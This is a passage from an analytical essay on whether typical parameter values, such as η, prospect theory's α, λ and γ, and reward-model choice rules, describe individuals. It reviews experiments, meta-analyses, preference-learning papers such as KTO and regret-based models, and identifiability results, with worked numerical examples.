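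This largely answers the concerns about sample size and hidden outcomes. But it makes the planning objection harder to dismiss, because participants could now see their wealth and the result of each gamble, although they still faced far too many possible futures to work through. The results are strong evidence against the fixed-η version of expected utility theory that Skjold and colleagues tested, but not against every theory in which people maximise the expected utility of final wealth.

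The two experiments are not fully independent. Oliver Hulme worked on both, and Ole Peters, who is associated with the theory, co-wrote the replication. A separate team, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, compared people's choices between gambles with and without time pressure in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022). According to Skjold and colleagues, risk aversion was higher for multiplicative gambles only when people had to decide quickly. Both Copenhagen experiments had time limits (2.2 seconds per choice in the replication), so the shared direction may depend on people making quick, intuitive decisions.

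### Differences that remain between individuals

The replication gives reasonable support for a typical value. Its 95% interval for the group's η was −0.08 to 0.27 in the additive session and 0.66 to 1.46 in the multiplicative one. Each interval includes the value predicted for that session, but the multiplicative interval is also consistent with an average of 0.7 or 1.4. The additive estimate was slightly above zero in both experiments. Skjold and colleagues speculate that people may carry over some caution from everyday life, where having no money changes the risks they face.

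The same data count against a shared value. People who were more risk-averse in one session tended to be more risk-averse in the other (correlation 0.44, 95% interval 0.21 to 0.63). If everyone had an η of exactly 0 in one session and 1 in the other, the individual estimates would differ only through error, and errors in separate sessions should be largely unrelated. Skjold and colleagues interpret the correlation as evidence of lasting individual differences. However, both sessions took place on the same day, so some of it may reflect mood or tiredness, and people who misremembered images in both sessions might also have similar errors.

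They also report that the average rise in η was nearly six times the standard deviation of the individual rises. This suggests that people changed by similar amounts, although partial pooling makes individuals look more alike than they are. People can change by similar amounts and still have different values of η. In the table, η rises by exactly 1 for all five people, but their values span two units in each condition.

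In the earlier experiment, differences from the predicted η were large enough to affect how fast wealth would grow: on both days, participants further from the prediction tended to choose gambles with lower growth rates. A betting study by Haghani and Dewey, which Skjold and colleagues describe, also found a fairly accurate average and large individual differences. Players could stake any share of their money in a repeated multiplicative game. They staked about 15% on average, not far from the growth-maximising 20%, but the amount varied widely between players and from one bet to the next.

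The evidence therefore strongly supports a shared direction of change under the conditions of the Copenhagen experiments. It moderately supports typical values near 0 and 1, but not assigning those values to everyone. Skjold and colleagues conclude that a complete theory of risk-taking must include both the effect of the type of gamble and stable differences between people.

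## Typical parameter values used as constants

Researchers often copy a group's typical value into a simulation or an algorithm as a constant, even though few members of the group may share it. The most familiar of these constants come from prospect theory. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated its parameters.

### The theory and its median parameters

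In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth. A change of x has the value

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

When α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. At λ = 2.25, losing a dollar is 2.25 times as bad as gaining one is good.

People also replace each probability p with a decision weight,

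w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values make small probabilities count for more and large ones for less. At γ = 0.61, a 5% chance has a weight of 0.13 and a 95% chance has a weight of 0.79.

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions and paid each a flat $25. The students compared each of 56 gambles, which involved only gains or only losses, with a series of guaranteed amounts to show which amount they considered as good as the gamble. Eight further problems, most of which mixed gains with losses, provided the data on loss aversion.

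The researchers then fitted the formulas to each student separately and reported the median of each parameter. They let α differ between gains and losses, but its median was 0.88 for both. The median λ was 2.25, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Later papers quote these numbers correctly.

Together, these medians predict some of the students' median answers well. They predict a value of about $37 for a 50% chance of $100 and about $77 for a 95% chance, and the median answers were $36 and $78. The prediction for a 5% chance is less accurate, at $10 compared with a median answer of $14.

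Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on the direction of people's choices than on these numbers. They warned that choosing a formula to estimate parameters mixes up a test of the theory with a test of the formula. Their main result was a fourfold pattern, in which people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. They checked each student's choices separately and found all four parts of the pattern in 22 of the 25 students. This supports premise 2 much better than a group average would, but it is evidence of a shared pattern, not of shared values of α, λ and γ.

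### Why separate medians may describe nobody

The median α may come from one person and the median λ from another. Suppose three people have the parameters in the table, all with a γ of 0.69 for losses. The last column shows how much each person would need to win on heads to accept a $100 loss on tails.

| Person | α | λ | γ for gains | Win needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 2.25 | 0.61 | $355 |
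| Second | 0.88 | 3.00 | 0.61 | $380 |
| Third | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.50 | $334 |
| Separate medians | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.61 | $274 |

Each of the three people is typical in two respects and unusually cautious in the other. They would all reject a toss that pays $300 on heads, but an algorithm using the medians would accept it on their behalf, even though every median is correct.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded from the low correlations between different kinds of gamble that there is no general trait of risk aversion. If people did differ along a single scale from cautious to bold, the problem would be smaller, because someone in the middle for one parameter would tend to be in the middle for the others.

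Their own data also show that the median parameters can predict poorly when combined. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the students required a median win of $202, but the published parameters predict $274 (last row of the table). Matching $202 with the other parameters unchanged would require a λ of about 1.7. Taking the medians separately could explain the mismatch, but perhaps not all of it, since Tversky and Kahneman report that fitting the median answers directly gave essentially the same parameters.

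### How much loss aversion varies

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that the 1992 paper gives no measure of how widely the students' values of λ varied around 2.25, although researchers in finance still use that figure in simulations. With 25 students, a 95% confidence interval for the population median runs roughly from the eighth-lowest value to the eighth-highest, so nobody can calculate the interval without the individual values.

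Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 papers in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The raw estimates had a median of 1.69 and a mean of 1.97. After allowing for the uncertainty of each estimate and for papers that reported several, they put the average between 1.8 and 2.1. This suggests that 2.25 is somewhat high.

Two narrower reviews they describe found lower averages. One covered 109 estimates from studies of brand choice and found an average of 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between the studies. The other reanalysed the original data behind 19 estimates, all from gambles mixing gains with losses, and found 1.31. The choice of studies and formula therefore changes the average by about as much as the difference between 2.25 and the broad average.

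About 94% of the loss-aversion estimates that Brown and colleagues collected were above 1, the point at which losses and gains count equally. Some of these estimates are pooled fits and others are means or medians of individual estimates, so they omit most of the variation between people, and the figure doesn't mean that 94% of people are loss-averse.

Comparing λ between people is also difficult because, as Brown and colleagues note, a person's λ depends on the unit of money if their α differs between gains and losses. With an α of 0.88 for gains and 0.95 for losses, a λ of 2.25 in dollars becomes 1.63 in cents, although the person would make the same choices. The 1992 median α was the same for gains and losses, but individual students' values may have differed between the two.

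*A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2018) shows how different the same data can look at group and individual level. Students imagined living to 70 in a given state of health and then dying painlessly. They chose between drugs that could lengthen or shorten this life, and repeated the task for four states of health. The method estimated the utility of extra years without assuming a formula such as x^α. The analysis covered 104 students.

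Median loss aversion was between 1.88 and 2.13 in all four health states, and utility at group level was close to linear. Individual estimates varied far more. In full health, the middle half of the students had loss aversion between 1.33 and 4.43. If probability weighting is ignored and utility is treated as linear, a student at the lower end would accept an even chance of losing one year or gaining 1.33 years, while a student at the upper end would need a possible gain of 4.43 years.

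The group's straight line came from averaging curves that bent in opposite directions. By one measure, 55 students' curves bent one way in full health and 49 bent the other way, and Lipman and colleagues classified nobody's utility as linear. Noisy estimates would rarely produce an exactly straight line, so the absence of linear cases is not very striking. Students were more alike in loss aversion, with 90 of the 104 on the same side of neutrality by one definition. The group result therefore describes the direction of most students' loss aversion well, but not its size.

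Some of the spread is probably noise. By the same definition, 37% of students switched between loss-averse and gain-seeking from one health state to another, with no systematic link to the state's severity. Each stage of the task used answers from earlier stages, so errors could also accumulate. Lipman and colleagues conclude that the median may be useful for populations but could misrepresent an individual's preferences.

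### Probability weighting depends on how people learn the odds

The constants for probability weighting are also limited because the 1992 students read the probabilities on a screen, whereas people often learn odds from experience. Hertwig and Pleskac (2018), in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*, describe a meta-analysis of more than 40,000 trials comparing choices based on described odds with choices based on experienced odds. When people chose between a risky option and a safe one, the share choosing the option with the higher average payoff differed by about 20 percentage points between the two.

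Researchers often explain the difference by saying that people overweight rare events when they read about them and underweight them when they learn about them by experience. If so, γ = 0.61 would distort the weights in the wrong direction for people learning by experience. Regenwetter and Robinson's reanalysis, which allowed for differences between people, found strong evidence for this reversal when it modelled the two kinds of choice together.

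Hertwig and Pleskac accept that the gap exists but doubt that probability weighting fully explains it. People who learn by sampling see different samples. Someone who draws ten times from an option with a 5% chance of a prize has a 60% chance of never seeing the prize. If they then ignore the prize, they may be weighting what they saw correctly. Hertwig and Pleskac also defend simplification in science, including the use of models known to be false. This defence is reasonable for a rough constant in a model that predicts group behaviour, but it is less helpful to a developer who needs to know what particular users want.

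### From prospect theory to a training loss

Prospect theory has also influenced how developers train language models. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of from comparisons. For each labelled response, training works as follows:

1. It calculates an implied reward r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to produce the response than it was before this training began.
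2. It subtracts a reference point z₀, which represents the average implied reward of the model's own responses. In practice, developers estimate z₀ by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts, and replace a negative estimate with zero.
3. It converts the difference into a value. This is λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable response and λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one, where σ is the logistic function.
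4. It subtracts the value from λ_D or λ_U to obtain the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small.

Suppose a desirable response has become 20 times more likely, so that r is about 3, and that z₀ is 1. With β = 0.1 and both weights equal to 1, its value is σ(0.2), or 0.55, and its loss is 0.45. An undesirable response with the same numbers has a loss of 0.55. Training reduces these losses by making the desirable response more likely and the undesirable one less likely. Here β controls how quickly the value levels off, so it isn't an estimate of anyone's consistency.

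KTO keeps the reference point and the S-shaped curve, which flattens as outcomes move away from that point. It drops probability weighting because people don't see the full range of responses a model might give. It also replaces the power formula with the logistic function, because the exponent makes training numerically unstable. The logistic curve flattens much faster. Raising a gain from 10 to 100 units multiplies its value by 7.6 under the power formula with α = 0.88, but by only about 2.2 under the logistic function with β = 0.1, when value is measured from the curve's midpoint.

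Neither 0.88 nor 2.25 remains in the standard version of KTO. The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default, so there is no loss aversion. When desirable and undesirable responses are not equally common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times that of undesirable ones. With one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U set to 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15.

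The recommendation came from tests of model performance and generally gives gains more weight than losses, the opposite of what people do in gambling experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that extra weight on undesirable responses may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output. The weights also depend on a response's label, whereas λ in prospect theory depends on which side of the reference point an outcome falls. During training, a desirable response can be below the reference point and still receive λ_D.

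### What happened when researchers changed the curve

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same language model with several versions of the loss and compared scores on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Training method | Mathematics score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
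| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Curve that is steeper for worse outcomes throughout, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Undesirable responses weighted twice as heavily | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable responses weighted twice as heavily | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The S-shaped curve clearly did better than the other two shapes on these benchmarks. The version that counted undesirable responses double is the closest to typical human loss aversion, and it did worse than standard KTO on both. On two other benchmarks, which test general knowledge and programming, it differed from standard KTO by less than two points.

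Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted the method to image generators and called it Diffusion-KTO. They compared the S-shaped curve with one that is steepest for bad outcomes, which they call loss-averse, and one that is steepest for good outcomes, which they call risk-seeking. Images from the S-shaped version scored highest on average with a model trained to predict which images people prefer. In a separate test, human judges preferred images from the S-shaped version to those from Diffusion-DPO, an image-generation version of DPO, 69% of the time.

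As with KTO, the best settings did not match human loss aversion. Li and colleagues got the best results when 80% of the training examples in each batch were desirable, although undesirable images were nearly three times as common as desirable ones in their data. They acknowledge that different people may have different utility functions and call the choice of function an open question.

### Better training and the theory of human utility

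These results don't necessarily confirm that the S-shaped curve describes human utility. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that DPO and similar methods succeed partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making. But they also attribute KTO's success to the S-shaped curve limiting the influence of mislabelled examples, an explanation that doesn't depend on human psychology.

Suppose a bad response is mislabelled as desirable, and the model correctly treats it as bad, so that β(r − z₀) is −5. The strength of the training signal depends on the slope of the curve at that point. The slope is 0.993 for DPO's curve and 0.0066 for the S-shaped curve, so the mistake has about 150 times as much influence with DPO's curve. The flatness of the S-shaped curve can be a disadvantage if the label is correct, because the model may fail to learn from a difficult but important example.

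Li and colleagues also credit the S-shaped curve with handling noisy and contradictory preferences. Their data contained many contradictions, because an image counted as desirable if it had won at least one comparison, however many it had lost.

Several results fit this explanation better than the one based on human utility. The labels behind the table above were synthetic, so the curve helped even when the model wasn't learning from people's judgements. The mathematics benchmark rewards correct answers, so success on it is weak evidence of how people value gains and losses. Li and colleagues also found an advantage for the S-shaped curve in a small experiment where the "desirable" and "undesirable" examples were points on a plane.

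The best evidence for the psychological explanation comes from human judges, who preferred KTO's responses to reference answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time. When GPT-4 was the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO's larger advantage with human judges may reflect its closer connection to how people value outcomes. But that advantage was only 5.6 percentage points larger than with GPT-4, which is about one standard error if the four figures are independent.

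The two explanations imply different results on clean data. If the benefit comes from ignoring bad labels, it should shrink as the labels become more accurate and consistent. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better than KTO when the data has little noise or contradiction. If the benefit comes from matching human utility, there is no obvious reason for it to disappear.

Better performance therefore supports KTO as a training method but does not show that its curve describes people. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

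### Fixed constants in reinforcement learning

Other research keeps the original constants and uses prospect theory as the objective. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) developed an algorithm that maximises the prospect-theory value of an agent's total reward. Their main example uses the common parameter values 0.88 and 2.25. They assume that the utility and weighting functions are already known, perhaps from surveys or behavioural studies, and leave inferring them from people's preferences to future work.

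The constants can change what the agent does as well as how much it values the result. Suppose an agent with α = 0.88 has one decision left and can take an even chance of gaining or losing 50 points. Without probability weighting, it will decline if it is 100 points ahead of its reference point and accept if it is 100 points behind. The best policy therefore depends on past rewards. Lepel and Barakat also show that probability weighting can make it best for the agent to choose randomly between actions, which is never necessary when it maximises expected utility. A designer who copies the constants also adopts these behaviours, whether or not the users would want them.

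The robot-navigation study by Tung and colleagues uses the constants to create artificial users. One group has the 1992 medians, while a second, more risk-sensitive group has an α of 0.80, a λ of 3 and a γ of 0.50. The learner based on prospect theory estimates these values from the comparisons, along with the reward. This led to better choices for both groups but made learning less efficient for users who followed expected utility.

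The first group differs from the typical 1992 student because Tung and colleagues keep the old values of γ but use a different weighting formula, w(p) = exp(−(−log p)^γ). At γ = 0.61, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.055 in the original formula and 0.079 in the new one. This doesn't invalidate the simulation, since researchers can give artificial users any parameters, but it shows that the same constant can have a different meaning in another formula. The users within each group share the same parameters, so the experiment doesn't test how well the learner would perform on a mixed population.

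## Different parameterisations that predict the same group pattern

Premise 3 requires that no rival parameterisation predicts the group pattern, but formulas with different constants can predict the same choices. The Copenhagen researchers compared growth, expected utility and prospect-theory models, though such a comparison can rule out only the models it includes.

### Curvature and consistency

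Even unlimited choice data cannot identify the zero point and scale of utilities. This is mostly harmless for one person, because changing them never changes which option that person ranks highest. Failing to identify the shape of the utility function matters more, because a system that maximises a function with the wrong shape will choose different options.

Suppose two people each have 1,000 points and can keep them or toss a fair coin that leaves them with either 1,600 or 700 points. One has η = 0 and the other has η = 1. If we measure wealth in thousands of points, both utility curves have the same slope at the starting point, which makes the two inverse temperatures easier to compare. For the first person, accepting the toss has an expected utility 0.150 higher than declining it. For the second, the difference is 0.057. If β is 6.7 for the first person and 17.6 for the second, both accept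 73% of the time.

| Wealth after heads or tails | Chance of accepting with η = 0, β = 6.7 | Chance of accepting with η = 1, β = 17.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 or 700 | 73% | 73% |
| 1,500 or 725 | 68% | 68% |
| 2,000 or 500 | 84% | 50% |

The more curved utility makes the toss less attractive, but the higher inverse temperature compensates by making the person respond more strongly to small differences. The second toss has a similar balance of risk and gain to the first, so thousands of choices between gambles like these would hardly distinguish the two people. The third toss distinguishes them immediately, so identifiability depends on which gambles the researcher offers as well as how many.

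Averaging over a group removes some of the information the third toss provides. If half the group resembles the first person and half the second, the group accepts the three tosses 73%, 68% and 67% of the time. A single person with η = 0.77 and β = 13 would accept them at the same rates. An analyst with only these averages could report a good fit for η = 0.77, although nobody in the group has that value and the average η is 0.5.

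### Goals and mistakes

These examples assume that people make random errors around their true preferences. If people can also make systematic errors, many more explanations fit the same behaviour. Someone who declines a toss between 1,500 and 600 points may have η = 1 and judge the odds correctly, or may have η = 0 and believe that heads comes up only 40% of the time, which would make the average outcome 960. A system designed to help would decline for the first person and accept for the second.

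In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out the reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

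Three explanations are always available:

- The person wants nothing in particular and has a fixed habit of acting this way.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and maximises it perfectly.
- The person has the opposite reward function and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

More observations can't rule out any of these. In the coin-toss example, further gambles could reveal the mistaken belief about heads, because it predicts a particular pattern of choices, but no number of gambles could reveal that someone wants the opposite of what they choose and fails every time.

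When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for any of the three explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so all three are among the simplest. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is likely to be longer. Reversing both the goals and the planner in that account adds very little length, so simplicity can't be used to tell even whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one.

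A fair objection is that the theorem allows planners that no psychologist would propose. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial. They conclude that learning people's goals requires what they call normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. These assumptions concern goals or rationality, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some of these assumptions.

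Taken literally, premise 3 is therefore false for every parameterisation. A usable version would be that no *credible* rival predicts the same pattern. We can use choice data to test the credible rivals against one another, but we have to decide which ones are credible on other grounds.

### Two ways to judge a delivery route

One way to make the problem manageable is to tell people what the reward is, so that researchers know the goals and can study how people turn them into choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) does this with a game in which a van drives around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the reward and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Entering a square with a coin adds 1 each time, and entering one with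 a roadblock subtracts 1.

People watched pairs of short clips of the van and said which they preferred. The usual model, which Christiano and colleagues also used, assumes that people compare the partial return of each clip, meaning the sum of the rewards within it:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(return of clip 1 − return of clip 2).

Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. They call this shortfall regret. Let V be the total reward that an ideal driver could still earn from a given square. When moves have predictable results,

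regret = V(first square) − (return of the clip + V(last square)),

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

Suppose the van starts ten moves from the destination on ordinary road, so V is 50 − 9 = 41. In clip 1 it drives three squares towards the destination. In clip 2 it shuttles on and off a square that has a coin and ends eleven moves away.

| | Return of the clip | V at the last square | Regret |
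|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1, towards the destination | −3 | 44 | 0 |
| Clip 2, back and forth over a coin | −1 | 40 | 2 |

The partial-return model predicts an 88% probability that people will choose clip 2, while the regret model predicts an 88% probability that they will choose clip 1. The two models make identical predictions if both clips begin on the same square, run until the game ends and involve no chance events. V at the first square is then the same for both clips and V at the end is zero, so only the returns matter. A researcher who showed people only clips that meet these conditions would find that both models fit equally well, however many people took part.

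After excluding people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, Knox and colleagues were left with 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured prediction error with cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to people's actual answers. Guessing scores 0.69. On data held back from fitting, the partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57.

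These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for people's answers. Regret was the better model, but it left most of the variation unexplained. Some of the error was unavoidable because people could answer that two clips were the same, and no model that has to favour one clip can score better than 0.69 on those answers. Pairs with the same difference in partial return also supported the regret model, because people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

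Everyone in this study learned the same reward function, with rewards given in US dollars. The pooled data therefore test the choice rule and contain little information about what happens when people want different things. This is a strength of the design because differences in taste can't be mistaken for differences in the rule, but it also means the result can't support a claim that one reward function describes a varied population.

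### When the wrong reward fits perfectly

The choice rule also affects which reward functions the data can distinguish. Suppose the van earned 1 for each ordinary move instead of losing 1, and every other reward also rose by 2. The return of every three-move clip would rise by 6. Since the partial-return model uses only the difference between clips, it would predict the same preferences as before. Yet the best strategy would be to avoid the destination instead of reaching it, because arriving ends the game and the van would now earn money by moving. A learner that used this model couldn't determine which of the two reward functions was right, even with unlimited comparisons.

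The regret model avoids this problem because changing the best strategy also changes which clips fall short of it. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model always identify a reward function with the same best strategies as the true one. A system that only needs to act well does not need the exact reward values. The proof assumes that people follow the model, which requires them to recognise good driving.

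Risk creates a similar ambiguity. In another of their examples, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. If people always choose the clip with the higher return, they will rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Inconsistent choices would help distinguish these cases, because how often people choose one clip over another depends on the difference in reward. But inferring the size of a preference from how consistently people choose requires the right model of their errors, as the coin tosses showed.

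Rewards learned from small sets of human preferences led to near-optimal driving more often with the regret model of choice than with the partial-return model. With larger sets, both models always produced near-optimal driving. However, Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, which without it had performed worse than random driving.

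For language models, the choice between the two rules usually makes no difference to training, because annotators typically compare single responses and there is no later stage of the task to consider. A follow-up paper, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cites a proof that the main method for training language models on human feedback can be derived from either rule, so the method's success is not evidence for one rule over the other. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, who wrote the follow-up, expect the choice to matter more when models carry out tasks with many steps.

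### Changing the rule that people follow

The follow-up mainly tested whether researchers could change which rule people use. Participants again learned a fixed reward function, and the experimenters varied how they asked for preferences.

The first experiment had three groups of about 40 people. One group saw the partial return of each clip, another saw its regret and the third saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but both displays shifted preferences towards the corresponding model. A second experiment trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group, and the training shifted preferences in both cases.

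The effects were less reliable when people trained on the van game and then judged clips from a spaceship game. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Regret training also had less room to improve results, because untrained people already followed the regret model more closely than people trained in partial return followed the partial return model.

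The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to favour a different model significantly shifted people towards the regret model.

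Every experiment except the first had only nine or ten people. The significance tests compared individual answers instead of people, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results, as with the 2,000 answers from 50 people in the chatbot example. The effect of displaying the numbers is the best supported because it was tested on the most people.

Even so, the results make it harder to use a group pattern to validate a choice rule. People with the same goals followed different rules depending on the display, their training and possibly the wording of the question. A good fit is therefore evidence about people using a particular interface. If a researcher asks about immediate outcomes and finds that partial return fits well, the question may have created some of that fit.

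Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead want to make the model's assumption true so that a system can learn the reward more accurately, and training annotators is a reasonable way to do that. But the learner may not recover the right reward even when people conform to the model. People trained in partial return followed that model more closely, yet the rewards learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return.

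### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model assumes that people know how the world works and what an ideal driver would do next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention an alternative that drops both assumptions, the bootstrapped-return model proposed by Marklund and Van Roy in 2024. It adds the rewards within a clip to the reward the person expects afterwards, whether or not that expectation is correct.

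In the example of the two clips, someone who knows the route values clip 1 at −3 + 44 = 41 and clip 2 at −1 + 40 = 39, so they prefer clip 1. Suppose another person wrongly believes the road in clip 1 is blocked further on and the van will have to turn back and take a different route of the same length. They think the van is thirteen moves from the destination at the end of the clip, which makes the clip worth −3 + 38 = 35 to them. They therefore prefer clip 2, although they have the same goals as the first person.

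A learner that assumed people's beliefs were correct might account for the second person's choice by assigning too high a reward to coins. If many people shared the mistaken belief, this distorted reward could fit the group very well. A model that allows for mistaken beliefs can avoid this error, but the same comparisons could then reflect either unusual goals or unusual expectations, so the researcher needs separate evidence about what people expect.

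### Learning a utility function from a sequence of decisions

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, studied what someone's behaviour reveals about their attitude to risk when the rewards are known. They assume that a person picks the strategy with the highest expected utility of total reward,

expected value of U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H),

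where r₁ to r_H are the rewards from H decisions and U is an increasing function of any shape. They also assume that the person makes no mistakes, which removes the trade-off with inverse temperature.

Behaviour in one environment still doesn't identify U. A single accepted coin toss showed only that η was below about 0.49, and here too the data are usually compatible with a set of functions. Lazzati and Metelli call this partial identifiability and prove that it can matter. Two functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well may lead to entirely different strategies if the rewards or probabilities change. Even in the original environment, a strategy that is almost ideal under one function can be clearly bad under the other.

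Observing the same person in more environments narrows the set. Lazzati and Metelli prove that U becomes unique if the observer sees all the best strategies for every combination of rewards and probabilities. No experiment can cover every combination, but the result shows why varying the environment helps more than repeating the same one. The result also assumes that the person has the same U in every environment, whereas under the growth theory U changes with the environment.

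They tested the model on 15 members of their lab. The participants imagined a ladder with four levels that paid €0, €30, €100 and €500 a turn, and they had five turns. On each turn they could:

- collect the pay for their level and stay there
- collect double with a 20% chance of dropping a level
- collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of climbing a level.

Ten of the 15 sometimes changed their action depending on how much they had already earned. Someone who maximised average winnings would have no reason to do this, but someone with a curved U might.

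The researchers also measured each person's utility separately. They asked, for example, what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good as €1,000 for certain. Someone who answered 40% has a utility of 0.4 for €1,000, on a scale where €5,000 has a utility of 1. Lazzati and Metelli then calculated how far each participant's strategy fell short of the best possible one, first using the participant's own measured utility and then using three utility functions that were the same for everyone.

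| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root for everyone (η = 0.5) | 13% |
| Measured separately for each person | 22% |
| Straight line for everyone (η = 0) | 28% |
| Square for everyone (η = −1) | 45% |

The common square-root function did better on average than the individual measurements. Lazzati and Metelli write that it outperformed each participant's own utility, but their table contains exceptions. The square root had the smaller shortfall for 12 people, the shortfalls were equal to the nearest percentage point for one, and individual measurement did better for two. One of those two had a shortfall of 2% under their own utility and 25% under the square root.

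Lazzati and Metelli offer two explanations for this result. People may be unable to apply the preferences they express about a single gamble to a sequence of five decisions, or the square root may happen to suit this simple game without working well elsewhere. The result therefore does not establish that one curve describes everyone or that measuring individuals adds only noise.

The measure is also biased towards some utility functions. If someone secures €64 when they could have secured €100, the shortfall is 36% with a linear utility, 59% with a square, 20% with a square root and 4% with η = 0.9. A more concave power function makes the same behaviour look closer to ideal because it shrinks proportional differences in money. The ranking of the three common functions is therefore weak evidence about people's attitudes to risk.

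For two of the 15 participants, the shortfall was at most 1% under all four functions, so their behaviour doesn't show which function is better. Adding more people like these would increase the sample size without helping to choose between the functions.

### Five hundred and twenty-six formulas

Researchers can also address the problem of omitted rivals by testing a very large number of them. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared 526 utility functions for choices that affect another person. They created these by switching 17 features on or off, such as whether people care about a stranger's payoff, whether they dislike inequality and whether the effect of a payoff is proportional to its size.

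The experiment used a game in which one player chooses between two options, each with a payoff for themselves and a payoff for someone else. The 73 undergraduate participants took turns choosing and predicting other people's choices, and each gave about 120 responses. All payoffs were random whole numbers from 1 to 5.

Varying the payoffs in this way makes more parameters identifiable. In the standard version of the game, one player divides a fixed sum. As long as that player keeps more than half, each point they give away raises the other's payoff by one and narrows the gap by two. Someone who gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.4 and ignores the gap therefore makes the same choices as someone who ignores the other's payoff and gives the gap a weight of 0.2. Adding choices that change both payoffs by the same amount can separate the two motives, because the gap stays the same.

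The best-scoring function has seven parameters. Four are weights on one's own payoff, the other person's payoff, being behind and being ahead, and three are exponents that control how quickly these effects grow. Most people gave a stranger's payoff a positive weight, but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They also minded being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what earlier research had suggested.

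To check their method, Stanley and colleagues simulated 73 players, mainly using the winning function, and ran the same comparison on their answers. The comparison picked the correct function out of all 526 whenever each player had completed more than 76 games. This is good evidence that the method can find a complicated function when it is the true one, but it is less informative about whether the method might choose a complicated function when a simpler one is true.

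The scoring rule gives some reason to worry about this. More flexible functions nearly always fit better, so the researchers added a penalty for each parameter. They counted seven parameters for the winning function, but they had fitted a separate set for each participant, which makes at least 511. One of their two scores, the Akaike information criterion, is twice the total fitting error plus two points per parameter, and lower scores are better. On the published figures, the winning function scores 258 points better than the best four-parameter function. If the penalty includes everyone's parameters, it scores 174 points worse. Their other score, which has a stricter penalty, would then favour an even simpler function.

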